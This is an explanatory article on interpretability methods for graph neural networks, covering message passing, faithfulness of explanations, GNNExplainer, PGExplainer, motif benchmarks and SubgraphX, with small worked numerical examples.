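# Interpretability of graph neural networks: post-hoc explainers and architectures whose weights map to input features

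## What a graph neural network computes and what an explanation should show

A graph neural network (GNN) makes predictions from graphs, which are sets of objects and the links between them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and companies use them to recommend products and detect fraud. A GNN's weights, the numbers it learns in training, seldom show which atoms, bonds or transactions led to a prediction. Some researchers therefore write post-hoc explainers, which are methods for finding the parts of the graph that drove a trained network's output. Others design the network so that each learned weight or function stands for something a person can name, such as one feature or one kind of connection.

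The reasons for wanting either are practical. *GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced an early post-hoc explainer, lists greater trust in the model, decisions where fairness, privacy or safety is at stake, and the chance to correct systematic mistakes before deployment. These reasons hold only if the explanation accurately describes the network. An explanation that looks right but isn't would create unwarranted trust and leave the mistakes uncorrected.

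### Graphs, features and distances

A graph consists of nodes and edges that each join two nodes. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested their network on Cora, a graph of 2,708 documents with 5,429 citation links. Each document has 1,433 features that record the words in it, and the network has to sort the documents into seven classes.

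Two matrices represent the graph and its node features. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature. The adjacency matrix has one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. The adjacency matrix also determines the shortest-path distance between two nodes, which is the smallest number of edges on any route between them. A node's neighbours are at distance 1, and a neighbour's other neighbours are at distance 2 unless they are also direct neighbours of the node.

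A GNN can make predictions about a node (the class of a document), an edge (whether two people know each other) or a whole graph (whether a molecule is toxic).

### Message passing and pooling

Most GNNs work by message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) gave the scheme a general form and showed that at least eight existing models fitted it. For each node v, the network computes a message vector for each neighbour, using the current vectors of v and that neighbour and any features of the edge between them. It sums the messages, and an update function turns the sum and v's current vector into a new vector for v. The network does this for every node at once and repeats it a fixed number of times. After k rounds, the vector at v can depend on any node within k edges of v, but on no others.

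The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is a plain and widely used version. One layer of it is

X' = σ(ÂXW)

where X holds the node vectors going in and X' the node vectors coming out. The product XW replaces each node's features with a new set of numbers, its channels, and each channel is a weighted sum of all the old features. W holds the weights, which training adjusts. Multiplying by Â mixes each node's channels with those of its neighbours. Finally σ applies a simple function to every number, for instance ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

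To build Â, Kipf and Welling add an edge from every node to itself, so that the layer includes the node's own features. They then divide the adjacency entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the number of edges at each node, including the self-edge. For example, if a node has two neighbours with no other edges, the counts are 3 for the node and 2 for each neighbour, so the layer adds 1/3 of the node's own channels to 1/√6, or about 0.41, of each neighbour's. These coefficients depend only on the graph and don't change during training.

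Other designs change the mixing step. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' vectors without dividing and passes the result through a small neural network. The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

A final layer computes a prediction about one node from that node's vector. A prediction about a whole graph first requires pooling, which combines the vectors of all nodes into one (Gilmer and colleagues call this readout). The result must not depend on the order in which a file lists a molecule's atoms, so pooling uses operations that ignore order, such as the sum, the mean or the channel-by-channel maximum. The choice affects what there is to explain, because a sum grows with the number of nodes that contribute, a mean reflects only their proportion, and a maximum keeps only the largest value in each channel.

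### Why the weights are hard to read

A linear regression can mostly be understood by reading its coefficients. The weights in W are harder to interpret, first because they mix features. Each channel in the first layer of a GCN on Cora is a weighted sum of 1,433 word features, and nothing in ordinary training pushes a channel to represent a topic or any other nameable concept.

Kipf and Welling also use the same weight matrix W for every node in a layer, which keeps the number of weights small. Because W has no entry for any particular node or edge, we can't tell from W alone whether the link between two documents mattered for a prediction. That depends on W, Â and X together.

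Kipf and Welling's two-layer network computes softmax(Â ReLU(ÂXW₀)W₁), where softmax turns scores into class probabilities. A large positive weight in W₀ can raise or lower a class's score, depending on the signs in W₁, and it has no effect at a node where ReLU sets its channel to zero. Without ReLU, one could multiply W₀ and W₁ into a single matrix with one number per feature and class. This would make the features readable but somewhat limit what the network can compute, and the matrix would still leave out the edges.

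Working backwards from the output does not really solve the problem. If a network ends in mean pooling followed by one linear layer, the class score is exactly the sum of one term per node, plus any constant. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) explains that CAM, an early method, uses these terms as the importance of the nodes. But by then each node's vector already contains information from its neighbours, so a high term may come more from the neighbours than from the node itself. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the assumption behind CAM as a heuristic that may not hold.

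Training does not reliably give each concept its own channel. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, tested this on artificial graphs where the relevant concepts were known: whether a node lies on a ring of three, four, five or six nodes. They trained three-layer networks with 16 channels, 250 times for each architecture, and then found the direction in channel space that best indicated each ring size. With mean pooling, at least two of the four directions nearly coincided (absolute cosine similarity above 0.9) in 87.8% of GCN runs, 64.1% of GAT runs and 44.4% of GIN runs.

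Sixteen channels are more than enough for four concepts, so lack of room cannot explain the overlap. Pertl and colleagues attribute it to message passing, because a detector for rings of three and a detector for rings of four both have to use many of the same short walks through the graph. Max pooling reduced the overlap at the nodes, though only to 78.8%, 63.0% and 41.2%. After pooling, it cut the share of GCN runs with overlapping directions from 44.9% to 20.2% but raised the share for GIN from 1.1% to 9.2%. These are small networks on synthetic graphs, so the exact percentages probably don't generalize, but the results make it hard to assume that each channel represents a single concept.

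### What kind of explanation

Most of the methods differ in two choices, one of which is scope. A local explanation accounts for a single prediction, such as why the network classed a molecule as toxic, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) assigns local explanations to justifying a particular decision and global ones to auditing a model before deployment. Yuan and colleagues see a trade-off in human effort. Local explanations are easier to understand because they refer to real inputs, but experts have to go through many of them. Global explanations need less checking, but their patterns may not occur in any real graph.

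Methods also differ in when the explaining happens. A post-hoc explainer is applied after training and leaves the network unchanged. GNNExplainer, for instance, learns a number between 0 and 1 for every edge of the input. The alternative is a network designed to be readable. Examples include self-explaining networks, which select a subgraph and then predict from it, and architectures such as RuleGNN and ShareGNN, which tie each weight to a kind of node pair. Kakkad and colleagues write that post-hoc methods may pick out features that only happen to correlate with the task, and that making a network readable often lowers its accuracy.

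A readable network's explanation is part of its machinery, but it can still misrepresent how the network reaches its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language models, argues that claims of inherent interpretability need testing by the same standards as post-hoc methods. Its example is attention, which many researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. For graphs, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that many self-explaining networks can predict as well as possible while their explanations have nothing to do with how they arrive at the label.

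### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation shows what the model uses, and plausibility is how well it matches the answer people expect. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

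They also argue that asking people cannot measure faithfulness, even indirectly. Suppose a system highlights randomly chosen meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are arbitrary and may be entirely unfaithful to the model's reasoning.

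The plausibility of an explanation is harder to judge for graphs than for images. Anyone can see whether the highlighted part of a photograph is the dog, but highlighted atoms mean little to someone who doesn't know chemistry, and Yuan and colleagues add that in some sciences even the experts don't know the right answer. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* calls the lack of known correct explanations outside artificial datasets the most fundamental difficulty, and treats evaluating faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

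### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the graph and observing the output. The explanation subgraph is the part of the input that the explanation marks as relevant, and its complement is the rest of the input. The explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when researchers keep the explanation subgraph and change the complement. It is necessary if the prediction changes when they change the explanation subgraph.

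Either condition alone is too easy to satisfy. The whole graph is always sufficient but explains nothing, as Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. They give the example of a molecule that a network classifies as mutagenic because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitrogen-oxygen group attached. A search for a sufficient subgraph returns the nitrobenzene along with some edges from other carbon rings, because the extra edges don't weaken the prediction. A search for a necessary subgraph returns only three edges. Removing them breaks the structure, but they are too few to show what the structure is. Tan and colleagues therefore search for a subgraph that is both sufficient and necessary, with a penalty on its size.

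Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, count an explanation as strictly faithful if no change to the rest of the graph alters the output and every change to the explanation does. For networks that never give two different inputs the same internal vector, they proved that the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is everything that message passing can carry to that node. For a whole-graph prediction, it is the entire graph. These explanations are the same whatever weights the network has learned, so they are worthless. In practice, researchers measure degrees of faithfulness instead, using formulas that differ in which changes they make and how they measure the effect. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called for a graded notion for a more general reason, which is that an explanation simplifies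 the model and so will be wrong for some inputs.

### A node with two neighbours

A very small network shows how much these definitions leave open. Node v has two neighbours, A and B, each with the single feature 1. The network adds up the features that reach v over the edges, multiplies the sum by 10, subtracts 5 and applies the sigmoid function. This function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. The output is therefore sigmoid(10 × number of edges present − 5), and an output above 0.5 counts as a yes.

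| Edges present | Score before the sigmoid | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | −5 | 0.0067 |
| A only, or B only | 5 | 0.9933 |
| A and B | 15 | about 1.0000 |

The earlier obstacles to reading the weights don't apply here, because there is only one feature and one layer, and W is the number 10. It is easy to see that the network outputs yes if v has at least one neighbour.

If both edges are present, edge A is sufficient to explain the yes output, because the answer stays yes without B. It is not necessary, because the answer also stays yes without A. The same holds for edge B. Only the two edges together are both sufficient and necessary, and they are again the whole graph. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for a classifier that outputs yes for any graph with an edge. If the graph has several edges, a single edge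 is a perfectly sufficient explanation but has a necessity of zero, and necessity rises above zero only when the explanation includes every edge.

Redundant evidence also occurs outside toy networks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), summarising work by Faber and colleagues, lists it among the pitfalls that prevent a fair comparison of explainers. The network may need only part of a pattern that the designers of a test planted in the graph. Another pitfall is a class that the network predicts by default. The example also has a default class, because with no edges the −5 makes the answer no, and an explainer has nothing in the graph to highlight.

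"Without A" can mean two things. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish between deleting an edge and keeping it but setting its message to zero. The two give the same output for a plain sum, as in this example, but not in a GCN. Deleting A's edge leaves v with one fewer edge, which raises the coefficient on B's message from 0.41 to 0.50, whereas setting A's message to zero leaves the coefficient at 0.41. Di Mauro and colleagues compared two rankings of edges, one built with each operation, on GCN and attention networks. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and network, the result depended on which operation the test used.

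The importance of edge A can be measured in several ways that give different answers, all of them correct for this network. Deleting A from the full graph lowers the output by 0.0067, which suggests that it hardly matters. Adding it to a node with no edges raises the output by 0.9866, which suggests that it matters a great deal. These two figures could also be averaged. Another option is to find the smallest set of edges that keeps the answer at yes, but either A or B alone is enough, so a method has to pick one or share the credit between them. Importance can also be read from the 10 in front of the sum, since each edge adds 10 to the score whether or not the other is present.

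## Learning which edges matter: GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that is enough to preserve a trained network's prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues introduced it in *GNNExplainer* and intended it to work for any GNN and any graph task. PGExplainer, published a year later, has almost the same objective but trains a second network to choose the edges. Both methods produce an edge mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge.

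### What GNNExplainer optimises

To explain the prediction for a node v, GNNExplainer starts from v's computation graph, which contains every node and edge whose messages can reach v. Within it, the method looks for a small subgraph S that, together with its nodes' features X_S, has the highest mutual information I with the prediction Y:

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class, and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only the subgraph. H(Y) is fixed because the network is already trained, so maximising the mutual information means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy −E[log P(Y | S)]. A cap on the size of S keeps the explanation short.

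Minimising entropy alone can favour a subgraph that reverses the network's prediction. In the two-neighbour example, the network outputs 0.9933 with one edge and 0.0067 with none. Both outputs have an entropy of about 0.040 (using natural logarithms), because entropy depends on how certain a prediction is and not on which class is predicted. An empty subgraph would therefore do as well as a one-edge subgraph. In practice, Ying and colleagues avoid this by minimising −log P(ŷ), where ŷ is the class that the network predicted for the full graph, so that only confidence in that class counts.

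### From subgraphs to a soft mask

A graph with 30 edges has more than a billion subgraphs, so trying them all is impractical. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge an independent probability of belonging to the explanation. Ideally, it would draw many random subgraphs using these probabilities and average the loss over them. To save computation, it feeds the network a single averaged graph in which each edge's weight is its probability.

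Jensen's inequality would justify this swap if the loss were a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the edge weights, but a neural network's loss generally isn't. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method often finds good explanations anyway.

GNNExplainer fits the mask by gradient descent. It stores one trainable number per edge, starting from a random value, and passes it through a sigmoid to get a mask value between 0 and 1. At each step, it multiplies the adjacency matrix by the mask, runs the network, computes the loss and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Ying and colleagues ran this for 100 to 300 steps per explanation.

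GNNExplainer adds two penalties to the loss. The first is 0.005 times the sum of the mask values, which favours small explanations. The second is the entropy of each mask value. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so penalising it pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over the node features, with one number per feature shared by all nodes in the explanation. Multiplying each feature by its mask value would miss some important features. If a feature's value is already 0, masking it changes nothing, even when the network relies on that 0. Ying and colleagues therefore replace a masked feature with a random value drawn from the data:

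X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

Here Z holds the random draws, F is the feature mask and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask value of 1 keeps the real feature, and a value of 0 replaces it with the random one. A masked edge has a weight near zero rather than a random value.

The last step turns the soft mask into an explanation subgraph. Ying and colleagues search for the highest threshold that still leaves an explanation of a chosen size. For a node prediction, they then keep only the connected piece that contains the node, because they know the correct answers on their artificial graphs are connected. They set the size to that of the correct answer on artificial graphs and to 10 on real graphs. A user who doesn't know the size or shape of the right answer would have to guess, so the example pictures in the paper probably make the method look somewhat better than it would in practice.

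To explain a whole class rather than a single prediction, Ying and colleagues propose choosing the node whose vector is closest to the class average as a reference, aligning other nodes' explanations with the reference's explanation, and taking the median of each edge. They tried this with ten explanations per class. On a dataset of molecules, the prototype contained the nitro group, NO₂, which chemists associate with mutagenic compounds. They note that aligning noisy subgraphs is difficult and that the approach needs more research.

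### The two-neighbour example under this objective

Suppose first that the mask can only keep or drop each edge to A and B entirely, and that each kept edge adds a penalty λ.

| Edges kept | −log P(yes) | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0067 | 5.0067 |
| A only, or B only | 0.0067 | 0.0067 + λ |
| A and B | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 + 2λ |

For any λ between about 0.0067 and 5, keeping one edge gives the lowest total. But keeping A gives the same total as keeping B, so the objective doesn't determine which edge to keep. A user who gets edge A as the explanation could easily and wrongly conclude that B is irrelevant.

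The penalty also determines how many edges the explanation contains. The published weight of 0.005 lies just below the range. At that weight, the loss is 0.0100 with both edges and 0.0117 with one, so the best explanation keeps both. A slightly higher penalty would remove one of them, even though the network would be the same.

Soft masks add more ties. If edges A and B have mask values a and b, the score before the sigmoid is 10(a + b) − 5. The loss therefore depends only on the sum, so values of 1 and 0 are as good as 0.5 and 0.5. The entropy penalty favours values near 0 or 1, but it is the same whichever edge gets the high value. The random starting point then determines which edge gets it, and a second run could well give the other one.

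### Evidence that no real graph contains

Yuan and colleagues point out that soft masks also have an "introduced evidence" problem. Any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that wasn't in the input. A real edge is either present or absent, so the network was never trained on a graph with 36% of an edge.

This can mislead. In the example, with λ = 1 and no entropy penalty, the optimal mask values add up to 0.72, for instance 0.36 for each edge. With this mask the network still outputs yes, at 0.90, and the total loss is 0.83. The best real subgraph has a loss of 1.007, so the optimiser selects an input that cannot exist. If a user then keeps only the edges with mask values above 0.5, none are left and the answer becomes no. A threshold low enough to keep one edge would keep both, because their values are equal.

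In this small network, the output rises smoothly between zero edges and one. A deeper network's output may not, because training constrains it only on graphs with whole edges. Its output on fractional edges is a side effect of the weights it learned.

The entropy penalty reduces the problem, but Yuan and colleagues note that the final mask is still soft. They describe other methods meant to avoid fractional values. ZORRO selects whole nodes and features one at a time, adding whichever best preserves the prediction when random noise replaces everything unselected. This produces no fractional values, but the greedy search can end with a poor combination. GraphMask trains a classifier to predict which edges can be dropped at each layer, and replaces each dropped message with a learned vector. Its masks are only approximately 0 or 1.

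### PGExplainer: one network that predicts the masks

GNNExplainer fits new masks for every prediction. In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) argued that this is too slow for large datasets and that separately fitted explanations give users little understanding of the model as a whole. Their method, PGExplainer, trains one small neural network to predict the masks for all inputs. It explains only edges, because Luo and colleagues considered explaining features to be much the same as in other neural networks.

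For each edge between nodes i and j, the mask network takes the vectors that the trained GNN computed for the two nodes and returns a number ω. When the prediction is about a particular node v, the network also takes v's vector, because an edge may matter for one node's prediction but not another's. The probability of keeping the edge is e^ω / (1 + e^ω), which increases with ω.

During training, PGExplainer samples a graph from these probabilities. Drawing a plain 0 or 1 for each edge would block gradient descent, because a tiny change in ω usually leaves the draw unchanged. PGExplainer instead draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and computes the edge's weight as

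ê = sigmoid((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

All the randomness is in ε, so ê changes smoothly with ω and the mask network can be trained by gradient descent. Lowering the temperature τ pushes the weights toward 0 or 1. With ω = 2, for example, the keep probability is 0.88. A draw of ε = 0.3 then gives an edge weight of 0.76 at τ = 1 and 0.99999 at τ = 0.1, while a draw of ε = 0.1 gives 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.12 at τ = 0.1. In the limit as τ approaches zero, each edge is either kept or removed.

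For each input, PGExplainer feeds several sampled graphs to the GNN and trains the mask network to bring the outputs closer to the original predictions. It uses size and entropy penalties like GNNExplainer's. According to Yuan and colleagues, the sampling largely alleviates the introduced-evidence problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the weights are still not strictly 0 or 1.

In the two-neighbour example, A and B have the same features. If their vectors are also the same, PGExplainer's shared mask network receives identical inputs for the two edges and must return the same ω, so it cannot choose A over B. If the temperature is close to zero and the penalty is 0.1 per expected edge, the best common probability is about 0.98, so the explanation contains both edges. With the same penalty, and with each edge either kept or dropped whole, one edge scores better than two under GNNExplainer's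 objective. I think PGExplainer's explanation is more informative here, though it contains more edges than the model needs to predict yes.

Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new graph faster than GNNExplainer because it needs only one pass over the graph's edges, whereas GNNExplainer needs a pass for each of its training steps. Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times faster, excluding the time to train PGExplainer's mask network. PGExplainer therefore saves the most time for someone who needs many explanations, and little or no time for someone who needs only a few.

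It is more doubtful that the shared network provides a global view of the model. Luo and colleagues say that it does, and Yuan and colleagues agree, but the NeurIPS (2020) reviewers asked in the meta-review that the PGExplainer paper not describe its explanations as global. Their request seems right, because each explanation still marks edges in one input graph. What the predictions have in common is encoded in the weights of the mask network, which is itself a neural network and hard to interpret.

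The same meta-review praised the empirical results and asked Luo and colleagues to make sure others could reproduce them. Lustrewilkin's *PGExplainer*, a copy of the method's code on GitHub, points to several re-implementations in the PyTorch library. These make the method easier to check, but they don't by themselves confirm the published scores.

### Tests with planted motifs

To score an explanation, researchers need to know the right answer. Ying and colleagues built artificial graphs for the purpose by attaching many copies of a small pattern, called a motif, to a larger base graph. The label of a node depends on its place in the motif, so they took the motif's edges as the correct explanation. Other researchers adopted these datasets widely:

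- BA-Shapes has a base of 300 nodes and 80 five-node "houses", plus some random extra edges. The base is a Barabási–Albert graph, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. The GNN has to tell whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside any house.
- BA-Community joins two such graphs and adds node features. It has eight classes, because the GNN also has to tell which half a node belongs to.
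- Tree-Cycles attaches rings of six nodes to a balanced binary tree, and the GNN has to tell ring nodes from tree nodes.
- Tree-Grid does the same with 3-by-3 grids.

Luo and colleagues added BA-2motifs, where each graph contains either a house or a five-node ring and the GNN has to tell which.

The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher mask value than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random mask values score about 0.5. An alternative is the share of edges in the explanation that belong to the motif. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey*, note that this share depends on how many edges the explanation contains, so researchers often cut the explanation to the size of the correct explanation.

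In the original tests, GNNExplainer beat edge gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0%, with the largest gain on Tree-Grid. PGExplainer improved on the best earlier method by up to 13.0% for node classification and 24.7% for graph classification. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) describes much less settled results from later comparisons: simple gradients often beat more sophisticated explainers, GIN networks are harder to explain than GCNs, and on some datasets existing methods struggle to be more faithful than a random choice of edges.

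Explanations are even harder to score on real data. Both papers used a set of 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a bacterium. GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings along with the NH₂ and NO₂ groups, which Ying and colleagues counted as a success. Luo and colleagues counted the carbon rings as a mistake, because they occur in both mutagenic and nonmutagenic molecules. Neither group could resolve this by looking at the molecules, because an explanation is supposed to show which parts the GNN uses.

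### When the network doesn't need the motif

The same problem affects the artificial graphs. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that a network can solve these tasks without using the planted motif. A faithful explainer would then mark other edges, or only part of the motif, and score lower as a result.

This could happen in Tree-Cycles. Most nodes inside a binary tree have three edges and those at the bottom have one, while a ring node has two unless it joins the ring to the tree. By a rough count, a network could classify nearly nine in ten nodes correctly just by counting each node's own edges. A second round of messages, which brings in the neighbours' counts, would correct many of the remaining errors, still without the network ever detecting a ring.

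For a typical ring node, the network that only counts edges uses two of the ring's six edges. An explanation that gave those two a mask value of 1 and every other edge 0 would describe the network accurately, but its AUC would be only 0.67 because the other four ring edges would tie with the edges outside the ring. An explanation that marked all six ring edges would get a perfect AUC, even though the network doesn't use four of them.

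The networks in the original tests may not have taken such shortcuts. Ying and colleagues report that their node classifiers reached at least 95% accuracy, which by my estimate rules out pure edge counting, though not a slightly cleverer shortcut. But because such shortcuts are possible, a high score is mainly evidence of plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if someone has separately shown that the network uses the whole motif. Li, Yang and colleagues similarly argue that people wouldn't need to explain a model if they already knew how it reasons.

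### Masks, gradients and deleted edges

Another way to assess GNNExplainer is to work out mathematically what its mask measures. Analysis by He and colleagues relates the mask to the edge gradient, the rate at which the network's score changes with the weight on an edge. Ying and colleagues had used edge gradients as one of the weaker baselines.

If the score for the predicted class keeps rising as the weight on an edge goes from 0 to 1, the best mask value for that edge is 1, however steep the rise. If the score keeps falling, the best value is 0. Under these conditions, and without the penalties, GNNExplainer keeps the edges with positive gradients and ignores the size of the gradients. In the two-neighbour example, both gradients of the score are 10 throughout, so without a penalty both mask values go to 1.

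He and colleagues tested this with a simple substitute called Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a 1 if its gradient is positive and a 0 otherwise. They compared its masks with GNNExplainer's by cosine similarity, where 1 means the masks are proportional. Their first test, which Faber and colleagues had also used, had graphs of 2,000 nodes, with 10 red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer network without a ReLU had to tell whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. It did so perfectly, and the similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998.

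This test also shows that GNNExplainer's users can't tell edges that count against a prediction from edges that have no effect. For a node with mostly red neighbours, an edge to a blue neighbour counts against the prediction and an edge to a grey one has no effect, but GNNExplainer gives both a value near zero. For two-class problems, He and colleagues worked around this by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as the target and subtracting the second mask from the first. The result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, which are much easier to compute directly.

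The match is weaker in deeper networks. In the second test, a four-layer network had to predict how many steps separate a node from the nearest of 50 infected nodes in a graph of 1,000. The network was again perfectly accurate, but the similarity fell to 0.847. He and colleagues also trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks with one to five layers on eight real datasets. When they lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification, so the condition behind the argument fails there. The masks still resembled Positive Gradients, which they attribute partly to the penalties that push the mask towards a few clear values.

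They also show that gradients can match the effect of deletion. If each layer has its own copy of every edge and the network has no ReLU or similar functions, the gradient of an edge in one layer equals the change in the score when that edge is deleted from that layer. This is because the score is linear in each copy. The equality fails for an edge shared by all layers, since a message may cross the same edge twice. Such a path contributes w² to the score, where w is the edge's weight. At w = 1 its gradient is 2, but deleting the edge lowers the score by 1.

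With ReLU, He and colleagues prove the equality only on average and under the strong assumption that every unit is active independently and with the same probability. In their experiments, however, layer-by-layer gradients and deletions gave very similar results on the infection test. The proofs mostly cover networks without ReLU on two-class problems, and they consider one edge at a time, which leaves out cases where edges matter jointly.

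The gradient also depends on which output is differentiated. In the two-neighbour example, deleting A lowers the score before the sigmoid from 15 to 5, which matches the gradient of 10. After the sigmoid, deleting A lowers the output by 0.0067, but the gradient is only 0.000003 because the curve is almost flat at that point. Yuan and colleagues list this flattening, known as saturation, among the weaknesses of gradient methods. Using the score before the sigmoid avoids saturation at the sigmoid, but not inside the network.

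For simple networks, GNNExplainer's hundreds of optimisation steps add little to what a single gradient computation provides. He et al. suggest that GNNExplainer may do worse than plain gradients on some real datasets because it loses the gradients' magnitudes.

### How stable the masks are

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to a graph's edges can greatly alter the explanation while the prediction stays the same. Explanations can also vary when the graph doesn't change.

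Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested GNNExplainer on a problem that network science understands well. They generated graphs of 300 nodes of two kinds, Barabási–Albert graphs and Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which links fall between nodes at random. Each node had four features:

- its degree, meaning its number of links
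- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, the share of its neighbour pairs with a link between them
- its core number, the largest k for which the node belongs to a subgraph where everyone has at least k links

They trained GCN, GAT and GIN networks with one to four layers to tell the two kinds of graph apart, and every network reached 100% accuracy. They then averaged GNNExplainer's feature mask over the nodes of each graph. This tests only the feature mask, because no particular subgraph determines the answer in these tasks.

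The two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed, so Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the most important feature. But the neighbours' average degree and the core number were frequently as important or more so, and the order depended on the architecture and the number of layers. Changing the size of the network's internal vectors or the random seed also changed the importances, sometimes drastically. Only the clustering coefficient's importance was stable, and it was low.

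A second experiment used randomised versions of four real networks of internet connections, US airports, human protein interactions and trust between users. Each network had 100 versions that kept only its numbers of nodes and links, 100 that also kept every node's degree, and 100 that kept all of this and how often nodes of different degrees link to each other. The GNNs again classified all the graphs correctly, and the importances varied even more with the number of layers.

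I think the mismatch with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it looks. In a Barabási–Albert graph where every new node brings three links, nearly every node has a core number of 3. Removing the nodes in reverse order of arrival shows this, since each has only three links left when it is removed. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, the core number varies from node to node. A GNN could therefore tell the two kinds of graph apart by core number alone, and an explainer that reported this would be correct. As with the planted motifs, we can know how the graphs differ without knowing which difference the GNN uses.

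The variation between seeds is more worrying, but Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that the GNN, GNNExplainer, or both could have settled on a different solution. Each new seed in this study also meant training a new GNN, and two equally accurate GNNs may rely on different features. Keeping the trained GNN fixed and rerunning only the explainer with different seeds would separate the two causes. The tie between A and B in the two-neighbour example suggests that some variation would remain even then.

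## Searching for the most important subgraph: SubgraphX

SubgraphX searches among connected subgraphs of the input graph, gives each one a single score, and returns the one with the highest score. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer instead score each edge separately, so the user has to turn the scores into an explanation. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced SubgraphX in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* as the first method to look for explanation subgraphs directly.

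### Why score a whole subgraph

One reason to search for subgraphs is that small recurring patterns often determine what a network does in biochemistry, ecology and neurobiology, whereas the edges with the highest mask values may be scattered across the graph. The other is that a group of nodes can matter a great deal even if no single member does.

In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) computed, for each group of atoms in a molecule, the part of the network's score that appears only when the whole group is present. In a 21-atom molecule containing benzene, the largest positive part came from the ring's six carbon atoms together. In a molecule that the network correctly classified as mutagenic, the interactions along the NO₂ bonds contributed more than the nitrogen atom itself. A list of scores for individual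 atoms would divide the ring's contribution among its six carbons without showing that all six must be present.

Yuan and colleagues require the explanation to be connected because disconnected nodes are hard for people to understand, but the network may use separate parts of the graph. If a molecule has an NO₂ group at each end and the network uses both, a connected explanation must either omit one or include the atoms in between.

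### The search tree

Even a small graph has too many connected subgraphs to score them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the whole graph or, for a prediction about one node, that node's computation graph. Each step down the tree removes one node and its edges from the graph. If this splits the graph into disconnected pieces, SubgraphX keeps only the largest. The descent stops when the subgraph is no larger than a limit the user sets.

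At each step, SubgraphX considers up to 12 nodes for removal and chooses the removal a with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ R(a) √N / (1 + C(a))

R(a) is the score of the subgraph that remains after removal a. C(a) is the number of times the search has chosen a, and N is the sum of these counts over all removals available at that point. Q(a) is the average score of the final subgraphs the search has reached through a. The constant λ sets how strongly the search favours removals it has rarely tried.

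Suppose λ is 10 and two removals both have R = 0.4. The search has chosen the first three times, with an average result of 0.5, and the second once, with a result of 0.3. The first scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and the second scores 0.3 + 4 = 4.3, so the search tries the second again despite its lower average result.

Yuan and colleagues set λ to 5 or 10 and ran 20 descents per explanation. Q cannot exceed 1, because it averages differences between probabilities, so at these settings the second term usually determines which branch the search follows. Twenty descents reach at most 20 final subgraphs, and SubgraphX returns the best of those, which may not be the best in the graph.

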